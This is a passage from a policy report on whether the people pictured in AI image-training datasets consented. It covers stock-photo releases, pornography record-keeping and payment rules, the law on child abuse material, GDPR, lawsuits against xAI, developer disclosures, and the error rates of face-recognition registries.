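| Released | 2025 | 2021 | 2023 |
| People | 1,981 | 3,011 | 5,567 |
| Material | 10,318 photographs | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos |
| Where | 81 countries and territories | Five US cities | Seven countries |
| Training allowed | Only for tools that detect or reduce bias | Not with the supplied labels | Some, under the licence |

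Counting each video as one picture, the three collections together amount to about 0.0014 per cent of LAION-5B.

Meta has published less than Sony about what its participants agreed to. The actors in the first version allowed their likeness to be used for "improving AI". Almost 5,000 test videos in a deepfake-detection competition came from the same recordings, and the organisers had altered the actors' faces in some of them. The permission is broad enough to cover this, but an actor might not have expected it.

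*The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023), Meta's paper on the second version, reports that participants agreed to the use of their data for assessing fairness. Meta's licence also allows some training, and the participants' form may have covered both uses. Xiang and colleagues complain that Meta gives no details of how it obtained consent, so outsiders have to rely on Meta's statement that it did. Anyone who appears in the dataset can email Meta to ask to be removed.

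### Do old stock-photo releases cover AI training?

Stock libraries have for decades collected signed model releases, where "model" means the person who poses. Adobe's *Model release* describes the form as a legal agreement between the photographer and the person depicted. It lets the photographer and Adobe's customers publish, distribute and license the picture for commercial use. Photographers need one even for pictures of friends.

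The photographer collects the signature and sends the form to the library, so the library relies on someone who wants to make a sale. Adobe therefore asks for a witness who is neither the photographer nor the person depicted, unless the form is signed with its electronic signature service. This safeguard is weakest for children. Under Adobe's *Model release requirements*, a photographer who submits pictures of their own child signs the form as both artist and parent, so the person who consents for the child also earns money from the picture.

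News photographs usually have no release. Getty Images says in its licence that it generally does not obtain releases for pictures marked "editorial", which it restricts mainly to uses such as news reporting.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether a release signed in, say, 2010 covers training. Training a product is a commercial use, and many people sign broadly worded forms to avoid approving every use separately. But a developer that trains a model does not publish or distribute the photograph in the ordinary sense. Inside Imaging, an Australian photography news site, noted in its coverage of a new Getty form that releases rarely mention biometric data, so the people who signed them had not necessarily authorised AI to analyse their faces.

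Getty Images (2022) introduced that form, the Enhanced Model Release, in March 2022. One of its lawyers, Paul Reinitz, said the industry needed to ensure it had "obtained the model's permission to use their image and data in this manner". The new form suggests that older ones did not clearly give that permission, though Getty may only have wanted to remove doubt. Input's *Getty's new model contract finally factors biometric data rights* quotes the new wording, which allows pictures to be "used to develop and improve machine learning algorithms".

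Even this form came out five months before the public release of Stable Diffusion. Getty's announcement discussed software that recognises and maps faces, so someone who signed that spring was probably not thinking of software that generates new pictures of people. However a court interpreted the wording, an older release is poor evidence of informed consent to generative training, because the people who signed it could not have known what they were agreeing to.

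Getty's licence suggests that the company is also unsure whether its releases cover AI training. For royalty-free pictures outside the editorial collection, Getty guarantees that permitted uses will not violate anyone's privacy or publicity rights. But it forbids customers to train AI on its pictures without special authorisation, and adds that it "does not represent or warrant that consent has been obtained for such uses", even for pictures with a signed release. This clause applies to customers, not to Getty's own image generator, and it does not prove that consent is missing. But if Getty knew that everyone depicted had consented to AI training, it could have offered the same guarantee for AI as for advertising.

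Getty Images' privacy terms for people who pose also limit withdrawal: only those protected by certain privacy laws can withdraw consent, and only to the use of sensitive data, including faceprints, the measurements that software derives from a face. Earlier uses remain lawful, and Getty may keep using the photograph itself as the release permits. It is unclear from the terms whether training an image generator counts as using the photograph or the sensitive data in it.

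### What the libraries say about their own generators

Getty Images trained its generator on 479 million images, according to a summary it published under European law. That is about a twelfth the size of LAION-5B, so licensed collections can be very large, although many of the images presumably show no people. In *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery*, Getty promises that the training set contains only licensed content and nothing scraped from the web. Getty's Andrea Gagliano told TechTarget (2024) that it also leaves out celebrities and other well-known people. This prevents some of the most obvious misuse, but it doesn't help the unknown people who posed for stock photographs.

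Adobe similarly promises in *Commitments to creators* that it trains Firefly, its family of image generators, only on content it has permission to use, such as Adobe Stock pictures and works whose copyright has expired. It also says it pays contributors, the photographers and artists who supplied the pictures. The people depicted receive only what the photographer agreed to pay them.

Some contributors were themselves surprised. One of them, Dean Samed, conceded that Adobe might have the legal right to train on their work because they had all signed its terms of service, but said that doing so was neither ethical nor fair (quoted in TechRadar's *Creators slam Adobe over Firefly AI training*). Contributors had an account with Adobe and could read its terms, while the people in their photographs had signed a form from the photographer.

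In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on Adobe Stock pictures made by rival generators, including Midjourney. Adobe said about 5 per cent of the training pictures were AI-generated. It had not clearly broken its word, since the contributors who uploaded those pictures had licensed them. But Midjourney's developers had trained it on LAION-5B, so Firefly may have been indirectly influenced by photographs of people whom nobody had asked for consent. Most of the people in the AI-generated pictures do not exist, so nobody could have signed releases for them.

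Shutterstock also supplies training data to other companies. Inside Imaging reports that Shutterstock has expanded its partnership with Meta for this purpose. Wolff (2025), in *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI*, treats licensing pictures and captions for AI training as a normal part of the stock business. These contracts are between a library and a developer. The consent of the person in a picture depends on a form that she and the photographer signed, perhaps many years earlier.

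### Age records and consent records in pornography

Pornography is the only setting where American law makes producers keep records on the people shown. The statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2257, covers pictures of actual sexually explicit conduct made after 1 November 1990 and requires their producers to keep records on every performer (govinfo's *Record keeping requirements*). Producers must check that performers are at least 18, record their names and ages, and state where they keep the records so that the government can inspect them (the Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C §§ 2257- 2257A Certifications*). A first offence can bring up to five years in prison. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2257*, the duty extends to people who put such pictures on a website, but not to companies that only host them.

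These are records of age. A producer can comply with the statute in full without writing down whether a performer agreed to anything.

The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, objects to the law. It argues in *The Free Speech Fight Against 2257 Regulations* (2016) that record-keeping means nothing to people who make child abuse images, while legitimate producers risk prosecution over mistakes in complicated paperwork. The association represents the businesses that the law burdens, but it is right that people who abuse children are unlikely to keep records of it. The records are more useful for showing that a particular picture is lawful. Dataset curators can seldom use them even for that, because the records stay with the producer when a crawler copies the picture.

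In 2021, a few months after Pornhub removed its unverified videos, the payment company Mastercard announced new rules requiring websites that sell adult content to document consent. Mastercard's *Protecting our network, protecting you* calls for "clear, unambiguous and documented consent", along with proof of age and identity for everyone depicted and everyone who uploads. Websites must also review content before publishing it, deal with complaints about illegal or non-consensual content within seven business days, and let anyone depicted ask for removal. The rules took effect on 15 October 2021, according to the Age Verification Providers Association's *Mastercard Specialty Merchant Requirements drive Age Verification*.

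Mastercard relies on the bank that handles a website's card payments to certify that the site has effective controls, and doesn't inspect the documents itself. The site makes a written agreement with each uploader. According to CommerceGate, a payment company, the uploader must then verify the identity and age of everyone in the video and be able to produce supporting documents, so the check on a co-performer starts with the person who wants to publish the video. Canada's privacy commissioner criticised Pornhub's owner for relying on uploaders' declarations, and the new rules improve on that by requiring evidence that someone else can ask to see. But an uploader who would lie about consent might also forge a form or pressure someone into signing one.

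Platforms also run their own checks. Patreon's *Payment Processors’ Adult/18+ Requirements* explains that the membership site must check the identity documents of creators in its adult category to confirm that they are over 18. This check catches underage uploaders but doesn't show whether anyone else in a video agreed to its publication.

Neither Mastercard nor the banks appear to have published figures on how often the documents are missing, forged or wrong. To measure this, an auditor could draw a random sample of videos, ask each site for the records and contact the performers directly. Without a check like this, outsiders can't tell how well the rules work.

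Much of the burden falls on performers. The American Civil Liberties Union's *How Mastercard's New Policy Violates Sex Workers' Rights* argues that sites can close because the rules are hard to meet, and that sex workers then lose income and move to less visible and more dangerous work. The ACLU opposes the policy, and its argument about harm to workers does not show that the consent checks fail. Identity records also create a danger, since a leak could expose performers' legal names. Sony avoided that danger by not asking for identity documents, but then could not be sure who had signed its forms.

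Mastercard's rules apply to publication, not AI training. They also don't cover sites that take no card payments, since those sites have no bank to certify them.

### GirlsDoPorn

The 22 women who sued GirlsDoPorn, a former Pornhub content partner, had signed contracts. Judge Kevin Enright of the San Diego Superior Court still ruled for all of them in January 2020 and awarded them about $12.8 million.

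The judge found that the company had recruited young women with advertisements for modelling work. Its staff then told them that the videos would go to private customers abroad on DVD and would never appear online, and paid other women to vouch for this. In fact, the business depended on publishing the videos online. The company argued that the contracts allowed it to publish the videos anywhere. The judge held that the contracts were invalid because the company had obtained them by fraud, and he gave the women the rights to their videos.

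In the federal case for sex trafficking by force, fraud and coercion, Ruben Andre Garcia, who recruited women and performed with them, received a 20-year prison sentence in 2021. Michael Pratt, who founded the site, received 27 years in 2025.

A company like this could have satisfied a bank checking documents under Mastercard's later rules. The women were adults, the company knew their identities, and the signatures were real. A reviewer who watched the videos and read the contracts would not have heard what the recruiters had told the women beforehand.

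A consent document is valid if the right person signed it and its wording covers the intended use, which a checker can assess by comparing the signature with a passport and reading the text. For the consent itself to be valid, the person must have understood what would happen and been free to refuse, which the checker usually has to infer. Consent can also exist without a document, for example when members of a running club are happy to appear on its website but have not signed anything.

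Better forms would have helped the women only a little. A contract that named the website in large print would have made the lie about foreign DVDs harder to tell, but the staff could still have rushed the women past it. Someone independent of the company could have learned more by phoning each woman after filming, before the video went online, and asking where she expected it to appear. A frightened woman might have given the answer the company wanted, but many of the women believed the DVD story and would have had no reason to hide that belief.

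## What must AI developers check, and what do they disclose?

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to search their training data for child abuse images or to ask the people pictured in it for consent. Most existing duties begin only when a company learns of a problem, such as an illegal file. European law requires a legal ground for using any picture of an identifiable person, but that ground need not be consent. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to publish about their data.

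### Why a developer might prefer not to look

American law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM. People who had fewer than three images have a defence if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but a developer who downloaded all of LAION-5B's pictures would have had at least hundreds. That developer would have to argue that it didn't know it had them, which is plausible if it never searched its data but not if it searched, found CSAM and kept it.

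Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. According to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, Congress raised the fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report in May 2024. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for a later one, up from $150,000 and $300,000. Providers must also preserve what they reported for a year instead of 90 days.

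But the statute does not require anyone to look for abuse material. Under its "Protection of privacy" subsection, providers need not monitor their users (GovInfo, 2022). Congress reworded that subsection in 2018 to also rule out any duty to "search, screen, or scan for" abuse material. Companies that scan their training data, as Amazon and others do, therefore take on a legal duty, backed by large fines, that they could avoid by not scanning.

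The word "provider" covers companies that run communication or online storage services. Google and Amazon clearly qualify, but a university group or a small non-profit that publishes a dataset may not, which would affect both its duties and its legal protection. A companion law (Counsel Stack, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*) shields providers from lawsuits and criminal charges arising from their reporting and preservation duties. It does not clearly protect even a provider that downloads a billion pictures to find out whether any are illegal.

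Publishing only links, as LAION did, may offer less protection than it seems to. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, point out that official guidance in the United States and Britain treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. Ofcom's guidance for online services also covers web addresses that lead to abuse imagery. The aim is to stop offenders from escaping the law by trading links or compressed files. A curator who didn't know what the links led to is in a very different position from those offenders, but the guidance still gives curators a reason to check the links they publish.

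Mai and colleagues find it difficult to apply the same principle to trained models, because a compressed file unpacks into exactly the picture that someone put in, whereas a model's weights can produce countless pictures that nobody stored there. The case for treating weights as images would be strongest if a model had memorised an abuse picture almost exactly, but hardly anyone could lawfully generate the picture to prove it.

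### Permission to search and permission to test

Two US senators have proposed the PROACTIV AI Data Act to reduce the legal risk for companies that screen their training data for known abuse images. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write voluntary guidance on screening, and would fund research on better methods. Companies that followed the guidance would get limited protection from liability, so that those acting in good faith would not face punishment for material their crawlers had picked up by accident (Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025)).

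This would remove part of the incentive not to look. However, the press release mentions protecting AI companies but not independent researchers, who found the material in LAION-5B. The guidance would address known abuse images but not intimate pictures of adults. The bill has made no visible progress. Congress Docket's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) lists only two actions, the bill's introduction and its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, both on 22 July 2025.

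Testing whether a finished model can produce CSAM raises a separate legal problem, because a successful test creates illegal material. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that in the United States, only law enforcement is allowed to generate new abuse images, and even hotlines are not. But police forces may lack the money or expertise to test AI models. Some developers test with harmless stand-ins, and others avoid such testing altogether.

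A company can promise not to sue researchers, but it cannot protect them from prosecution. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which proposes such promises for other kinds of safety research, acknowledges this limit. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Stanford researchers have asked Congress to let technology companies test their models for the ability to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without fear of prosecution. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks state legislatures for a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". This would benefit both OpenAI and anyone who wants evidence that its safeguards work.

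Britain has gone further by allowing the government, under section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, to authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or non-consensual intimate images of adults. Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute, reported in November 2026 that the scheme was not yet operating. The Act also makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute an AI tool made with the intention of producing CSAM. The offence does not cover a general image generator that is merely capable of producing it.

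The British scheme will reveal little about training data. Models can combine what they learned from legal pictures, so an abuse image produced in a test would not prove that the developer had trained on abuse images. Someone would still have to examine the dataset to establish that, but the testing defence is about what models can produce.

### What American law offers adults

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main federal law on non-consensual intimate imagery, criminalises distributing such pictures but not creating or possessing them, as Mai and colleagues note. The Act therefore doesn't cover a developer who trains on a leaked picture without publishing it. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove a reported picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove duplicates (Pfefferkorn 2026, *Hey Platforms*), but developers who already have the picture can keep it.

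Bills in Congress focus more on copyright owners than on the people depicted in training images. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by a law firm, includes the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their works. The tracker lists no similar bill for people who want to know whether a developer trained on pictures of them. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or spread them, but it doesn't cover the data used to train the image generator.

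Illinois comes closest to requiring consent. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids companies from collecting a scan of someone's face geometry without first explaining why and getting a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The Act excludes photographs themselves, although several courts have held that it covers face measurements taken from photographs.

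Two cases show how little Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act may help people in training data. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of nearly a million Flickr photographs with measurements of the faces. Two Illinois residents who appeared in it sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded it. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies because too little of their conduct took place in Illinois. In the other case, Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's software had turned his face into a string of numbers to check whether it matched a user. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Act did not cover those numbers because they could not identify him.

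An image generator normally learns from whole pictures without measuring faces to identify people, so its developer has a good argument that the Act does not apply. A developer who used face recognition to sort the pictures by person would have a much weaker argument. The Act therefore protects people against one way of processing their photographs, but does not settle whether anyone may train on those photographs.

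California's AB 2013 instead requires disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians have had to publish a summary of their training data. They must describe the sources, give the approximate amount of data, and state whether they bought or licensed any of it, when they collected it and how they cleaned it. xAI sued to stop the law, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets, but a federal court refused in 2026 to block it.

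Developers must also state whether their datasets contain personal information, but AB 2013 uses the definition in California's privacy law, which excludes much publicly available information. The exclusion can cover information that a person made public, that appeared in widely distributed media, or that someone else passed on after the person shared it without restricting the audience. A developer might therefore train on millions of photographs of recognisable people and state that most of the photographs contain no personal information under that definition. Developers need not say in their summary whether anyone depicted consented, and AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own for an inadequate summary.

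### When European law demands consent

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a picture of an identifiable person is personal data, even if it is publicly available. Anyone who uses it needs one of six legal grounds. A developer of an image generator would normally choose either consent or legitimate interests.

Consent must be specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give, and the developer must be able to prove it was given. A developer that scrapes billions of pictures cannot meet those conditions. The British data protection regulator, which applies very similar rules, concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interests was the only available legal basis for training generative models on scraped personal data.

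The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how to apply that ground to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted the same month. The developer must pass three tests. It must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, such as building a useful product. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest, so it fails this test if it could achieve the same result with less personal data. Finally, the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

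The third test depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. The Board lists factors for regulators to consider, including where the data came from, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, and whether they know the data is online. These three factors suggest that the woman at the running club's dinner had little reason to expect the developer to use her photograph. She did not post it, she has never dealt with the developer, and she may not know it is online.

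A developer can strengthen its case by reducing the harm. The Board suggests leaving out sensitive sources, respecting websites' objections to scraping, and giving people time to object before training starts. It does not decide whether any particular model passes. Under the GDPR, developers must also give special weight to children's interests, which makes it harder to justify using family photographs than press pictures of politicians.

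European law is stricter about sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion, sexual orientation and sex life. Legitimate interests alone cannot justify using it. The developer also needs an exception, such as the person's explicit consent or the person having "manifestly made public" the information. A photograph is not sensitive just because it shows a face, but an intimate picture leaked by a former partner concerns the sex life of the woman in it, and she did not make it public. No exception clearly allows a commercial developer to train on it without her explicit consent.

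Scraped datasets mix pictures that contain sensitive data with billions of others. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority that the ban on using sensitive data can apply to a whole collection if a company gathers it as a single block and even one item is sensitive. Read literally, the ruling would make almost any web-scale image dataset unlawful.

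In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. It accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis, and held in effect that the ban on processing sensitive data would protect other people mentioned or shown in the posts only once they asked Meta to remove their data. This was an urgent ruling that covered only Meta's plans, and Meta had told its users about them and let them object. The decision is less helpful to developers who scrape the open web, because they have no users to notify.

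In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to state that legitimate interests can justify developing AI, with an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also add an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set even though the developer tried to keep it out. This exception would help developers with pictures like the leaked photograph described above, which no filter recognised. Both changes needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

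Regulators can act against models as well as datasets. Under the Board's opinion, they can order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully. The Board also expects a company that uses someone else's model to make a reasonable check of how the developer trained it. But if nobody can realistically extract personal data from the finished model, the GDPR may not apply to its later use, even if the training was unlawful. The opinion mostly does not address sensitive data.

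The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, which can include large image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's template, developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the websites from which they scraped the most content, normally the top tenth. They must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal material.

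The public could learn from these summaries which models were trained on LAION-5B or its successor, which would be an advance. The summaries would help the woman from the running club very little, because a small club's website would hardly ever rank in the top tenth. The template also doesn't cover how many abuse images the developer found or how many of the people shown had consented.

### The survivor's case against xAI

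One lawsuit may test what a court can find out about a closed dataset. On 26 August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI under the name Jane Doe 1 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that the American hotline first identified her in the early 2000s and that images of her abuse have circulated for about two decades. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) describes the case, filed in San Jose, as a proposed class action that could include thousands of people.

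The complaint makes several claims that need different evidence. One is that Grok has generated new abuse images of her, some of which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection has reportedly identified. Another is that xAI trained Grok on the original abuse images. A third is that xAI also trains Grok on public X posts and on images Grok generated, so that new abuse images shape later versions of the model.

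The first claim does not prove the second. The complaint also alleges that Grok alters real photographs that users supply. Someone could have uploaded an old picture of Doe and asked for a new version, which Grok could have produced without training on her images. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports an allegation that well-known hash values of her material have shown up in pictures made with Grok. The hash of an old picture matches a new one only if the two are nearly the same, so a match suggests an edited upload at least as much as training.

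The evidence for the third claim is also indirect. According to CyberScoop, the complaint relies on terms of service that treat whatever people post on X as training material. Those terms show what xAI allowed itself to use, but a filter could have removed abuse images before training. The complaint gives little detail about how her pictures entered the original dataset. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, an expert could compare NCMEC's hashes with xAI's records of its training files. That comparison would be far better evidence than anything Grok generates.

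Doe is suing xAI under Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography offences recover at least $150,000 per violation. If a court awarded that minimum once to each of 2,000 people, xAI would owe $300 million. She also wants the court to order xAI to stop producing and possessing such images and to destroy the ones it has. Tech Times UK reports that she argues deleting files is not enough while the model keeps what it learned from them. By that reasoning, she would need an order to delete or retrain the model, but her reported demands don't include one.

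xAI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment, and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to the AFP news agency, whose report The Star carried. In January 2026 Elon Musk had written that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, but that was about what Grok produces. No response from xAI to the training allegation has been reported, nor any ruling on it.

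In other cases, xAI has put the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM, the first such case, while facing suits that blamed the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). xAI says it sent NCMEC more than 73,000 reports in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests (Tech Times UK). Neither figure measures what was in the training data. Plaintiffs in a separate class action allege that xAI failed to report adequately (Michigan Public, 2026).

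Plaintiffs in a January 2026 deepfake suit accused xAI of not using standard filters to remove sexual and abusive content from training data, and argued that Grok could not have made the deepfakes if it had (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). That second claim is too strong, because the experiments by Creţu and colleagues and the case of Stable Diffusion 2 suggest that a model can still make such images even if its developer filtered the training data carefully.

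The suit by three Tennessee teenagers over Grok's pictures now also names Stability AI as a defendant. LAION-5B, which outsiders have searched, offers a starting point for finding out what was in the training data of Stability's early models. The plaintiffs have no such starting point for Grok, because xAI's dataset is closed. Publishing training data therefore makes a developer easier to sue, which gives other developers a strong reason to keep theirs secret.

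### Voluntary promises

In April 2024 ten companies committed to *Safety by Design*, a set of principles written by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network of people who work on technology and society. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Kale and colleagues treat the principles as the industry's current consensus, though Portnoff works for Thorn, which helped write them.

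The companies made three promises about training data: to avoid sources with a known risk of containing abuse images, to detect and remove such images and report confirmed ones, and to address the risk of having pictures of children alongside adult sexual content. The first two go beyond American law, which doesn't require companies to search for these images. The third is looser, since a company could "address" the risk by removing all pornography, removing children from part of the data, or relying on filters after training.

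The original ten signatories did not include several important developers, such as xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, Runway and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX. Some of these developers may do as much as the signatories or more. None of the promises concerns adults' consent, because the principles are about children.

Thorn has published progress reports on some of the smaller companies. The one on Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for films, is the most relevant to consent. Metaphysic obtained its data from film studios, which had to guarantee that the data was legal and get consent from the people shown before handing it over. Civitai's reports mainly covered what users upload and request, since its main business is hosting other people's models.

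Metaphysic's arrangement shows that a developer can ask for depicted people's consent when it buys a limited amount of data from businesses that already have contracts with actors. It does not show that a company like Google could do the same for pictures from the open web. The reports rest mostly on what the companies told Thorn. They list the measures each company says it adopted, but not how many abuse images remained afterward.

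### What system cards leave out

Developers often publish a system card or model card with a new model. OpenAI's September 2025 card for its video generator Sora 2 describes the training data in general terms, as data from the public internet, partners, users and the people who help train the model. According to the card, OpenAI also filters the data and uses classifiers to help keep out harmful content such as sexual material involving minors. Google's 2025 card for its video generator Veo 3 is similarly brief and mentions filtering for safety, compliance and quality.

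Black Forest Labs was more specific about FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model it released in 2025. It said it had filtered several kinds of explicit content from the data for the first and largest stage of training, and had worked with the IWF to filter known CSAM from the data for the later stages. The wording does not make clear whether anyone checked the much larger first dataset against a hotline's list of known CSAM.

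None of these three cards gives the number of abuse images found, the detector's threshold, or an estimate of what it missed. None states how many of the people in the training data agreed to be there. The cards discuss consent only for what users generate. Sora 2 launched with a feature that let people record their own likeness and choose who could put them in a video, but OpenAI described no similar permission from the people depicted in the training data.

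Adobe and Getty Images promise more about their sources, but these promises mainly cover licences from photographers. Outsiders cannot check whether Runway's filters for sexual content work on its own data.

Whether anyone can check such a statement depends mostly on who else holds a record of it.

| What a developer might state | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| "We have access to a hotline's hash list" | The hotline, and the public if the hotline names its members |
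| "We reported abuse images to NCMEC" | NCMEC, which publishes counts by company but may not know what each report concerned |
| "We trained on this public dataset" | Nobody fully, though others can search the same dataset |
| "We compared every picture with the list" | An auditor with access to the company's files and records |
| "Our classifier removed nearly all abuse images" | An auditor who also had a hotline's help to test it lawfully |
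| "We licensed all our pictures" | An auditor who could see the contracts |
| "Everyone depicted agreed" | An auditor who could see the releases and contact some of the people |

Outsiders can test a released model, but that seldom helps with the last four statements. Tests for whether a diffusion model trained on a particular picture miss most of its training pictures, so a woman who suspects that a company used her photograph would usually get no answer from such a test.

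Companies have some good reasons for being vague about their safeguards. Kale and colleagues note that developers typically describe their safeguards only at a high level, and that offenders work together to get around them. Publishing a detector's threshold could help someone get a picture past it. But a company could publish which hotline's list it used, how many pictures it compared with that list, how many matched, and how many of those matches a person confirmed, without helping offenders. Amazon released some of those numbers in its letter to Senator Grassley.

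## Could consent be verified for everyone in a web-scale dataset?

Hong and colleagues ran two face detectors on 100,000 images chosen at random from CommonPool. One found faces in about 25,000 of them and the other in about 19,000. Both detectors make mistakes, but a reasonable estimate is that a fifth of the pictures show a face, or about 2.5 billion of CommonPool's 12.8 billion. More pictures than that show people, since some people are photographed from behind.

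Checking a billion pictures at one minute each would take 16.7 million hours, or about 8,300 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. At the same rate, CommonPool's 2.5 billion pictures with faces would take about 21,000 person-years and cost about $625 million at $15 an hour. Most universities could not afford that, but the largest AI companies could, so the labour alone does not make the task impossible.

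A minute is long enough to read a consent form that comes with a picture, but web pictures have no such form, so the checker would first have to work out who is shown. Hong and colleagues examined 854 CommonPool pictures of human faces by hand, and only 52 (6 per cent) had a name in the caption or the picture. The share may be higher among other pictures, because the dataset's face detector had missed these ones and most of the faces were small. A picture file's metadata can also include names, but the fields are for the camera's owner and the artist, not the people shown.

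A name alone doesn't tell a checker how to contact someone, and many people share the same name. Hong and colleagues required three matching details to link a résumé to a real person, and a résumé contains far more identifying information than a snapshot. The checker would then have to repeat the search for every bystander in the photo.

Writing to the uploader would be easier, but the dataset's table does not give the page where the picture appeared. Lee and colleagues recommend recording it in future datasets, which would take little effort and give a checker somewhere to start. For the picture of the running club's dinner, the page would lead to the club's secretary, who could explain how the picture got online but has no authority to consent for the six people at the table.

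Hiring more checkers would not supply any of this missing information, so the practical proposals replace investigating each picture with something software can check.

### A registry of consenting faces

Suppose people willing to appear in training data could enrol their faces in a central registry. A curator's software would find each face in a picture, turn it into a template (a list of numbers describing the face) and compare it with every template in the registry. The curator would keep the picture only if every face matched someone who had consented.

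Checking a dataset against a consent registry requires a biometric search of everyone in it, including children, people who have never heard of the registry, and people who want nothing to do with AI. The curator would have to measure these people's faces to learn that they had not consented. Regulators have fined Clearview AI for building a face-recognition database from scraped photographs, and a curator would have to explain why this search was different.

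Face-recognition software also makes errors. Its false match rate, f, is the chance that it mistakes two different people for the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, approximates the chance that a search produces a false match as f multiplied by the number of people enrolled, N (*Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, 2022). With a million people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a million, each search would produce one false match on average.

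The approximation works only when the result is well below 1. If the comparisons are independent, the exact chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>, which is 63 per cent in this example.

| People enrolled | One false match per million comparisons | One false match per billion comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% of searches | 0.001% of searches |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
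| 100 million | Nearly 100% | 10% |

Good face recognition software can keep false alarms rare without missing many people. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that the best algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found while giving a false alarm in one search out of 1,000.

The technology has improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced that it had come first in NIST's largest test, against 12 million identities, and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent since 2025. Mid-ranking software is also accurate. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an algorithm that ranked 112th out of more than 350 failed to match 1.08 per cent of pairs of border photographs of the same person,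 at one false match per million comparisons.

Even the best of these would be poor at proving consent, for the same reason that an accurate detector of abuse images produces mostly false alarms. A registry of a million people would cover about one in 8,000 of the world's population. If they appeared in pictures as often as anyone else, and each picture showed one face, about 310,000 of CommonPool's 2.5 billion pictures with faces would show someone enrolled. At one false alarm per 1,000 searches, the software would also accept about 2.5 million pictures of people who had never enrolled, so about eight out of nine accepted pictures would be mistakes.

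The same software would work much better with a registry of people who object. Each false alarm would then remove only one harmless picture, and losing 2.5 million out of 2.5 billion would make no difference to training. Web pictures are less clear than NIST's test photographs, though, so the software would not catch nearly all pictures of the objectors, as it would at that clarity. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that missed matches depend strongly on image quality. CommonPool's download tool shrinks pictures to at most 512 pixels on the longer side, and a face in the background may be less than 20 pixels across.

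The errors would also affect some groups more than others. In 2019 NIST found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, although the most accurate algorithms had smaller gaps. Software is more likely to confuse people of the same sex, age group and ethnic background, so a person's risk of a false match depends on who else has enrolled. Suppose a registry holds 200,000 people from a woman's own group and 800,000 others, and her false match rate is one in 100,000 within her group and one in 10 million outside it. She would have on average 2 false matches from her own group and 0.08 from the others. A man whose rate within his own group was one in a million would have on average 0.2 false matches from 200,000 people in that group.

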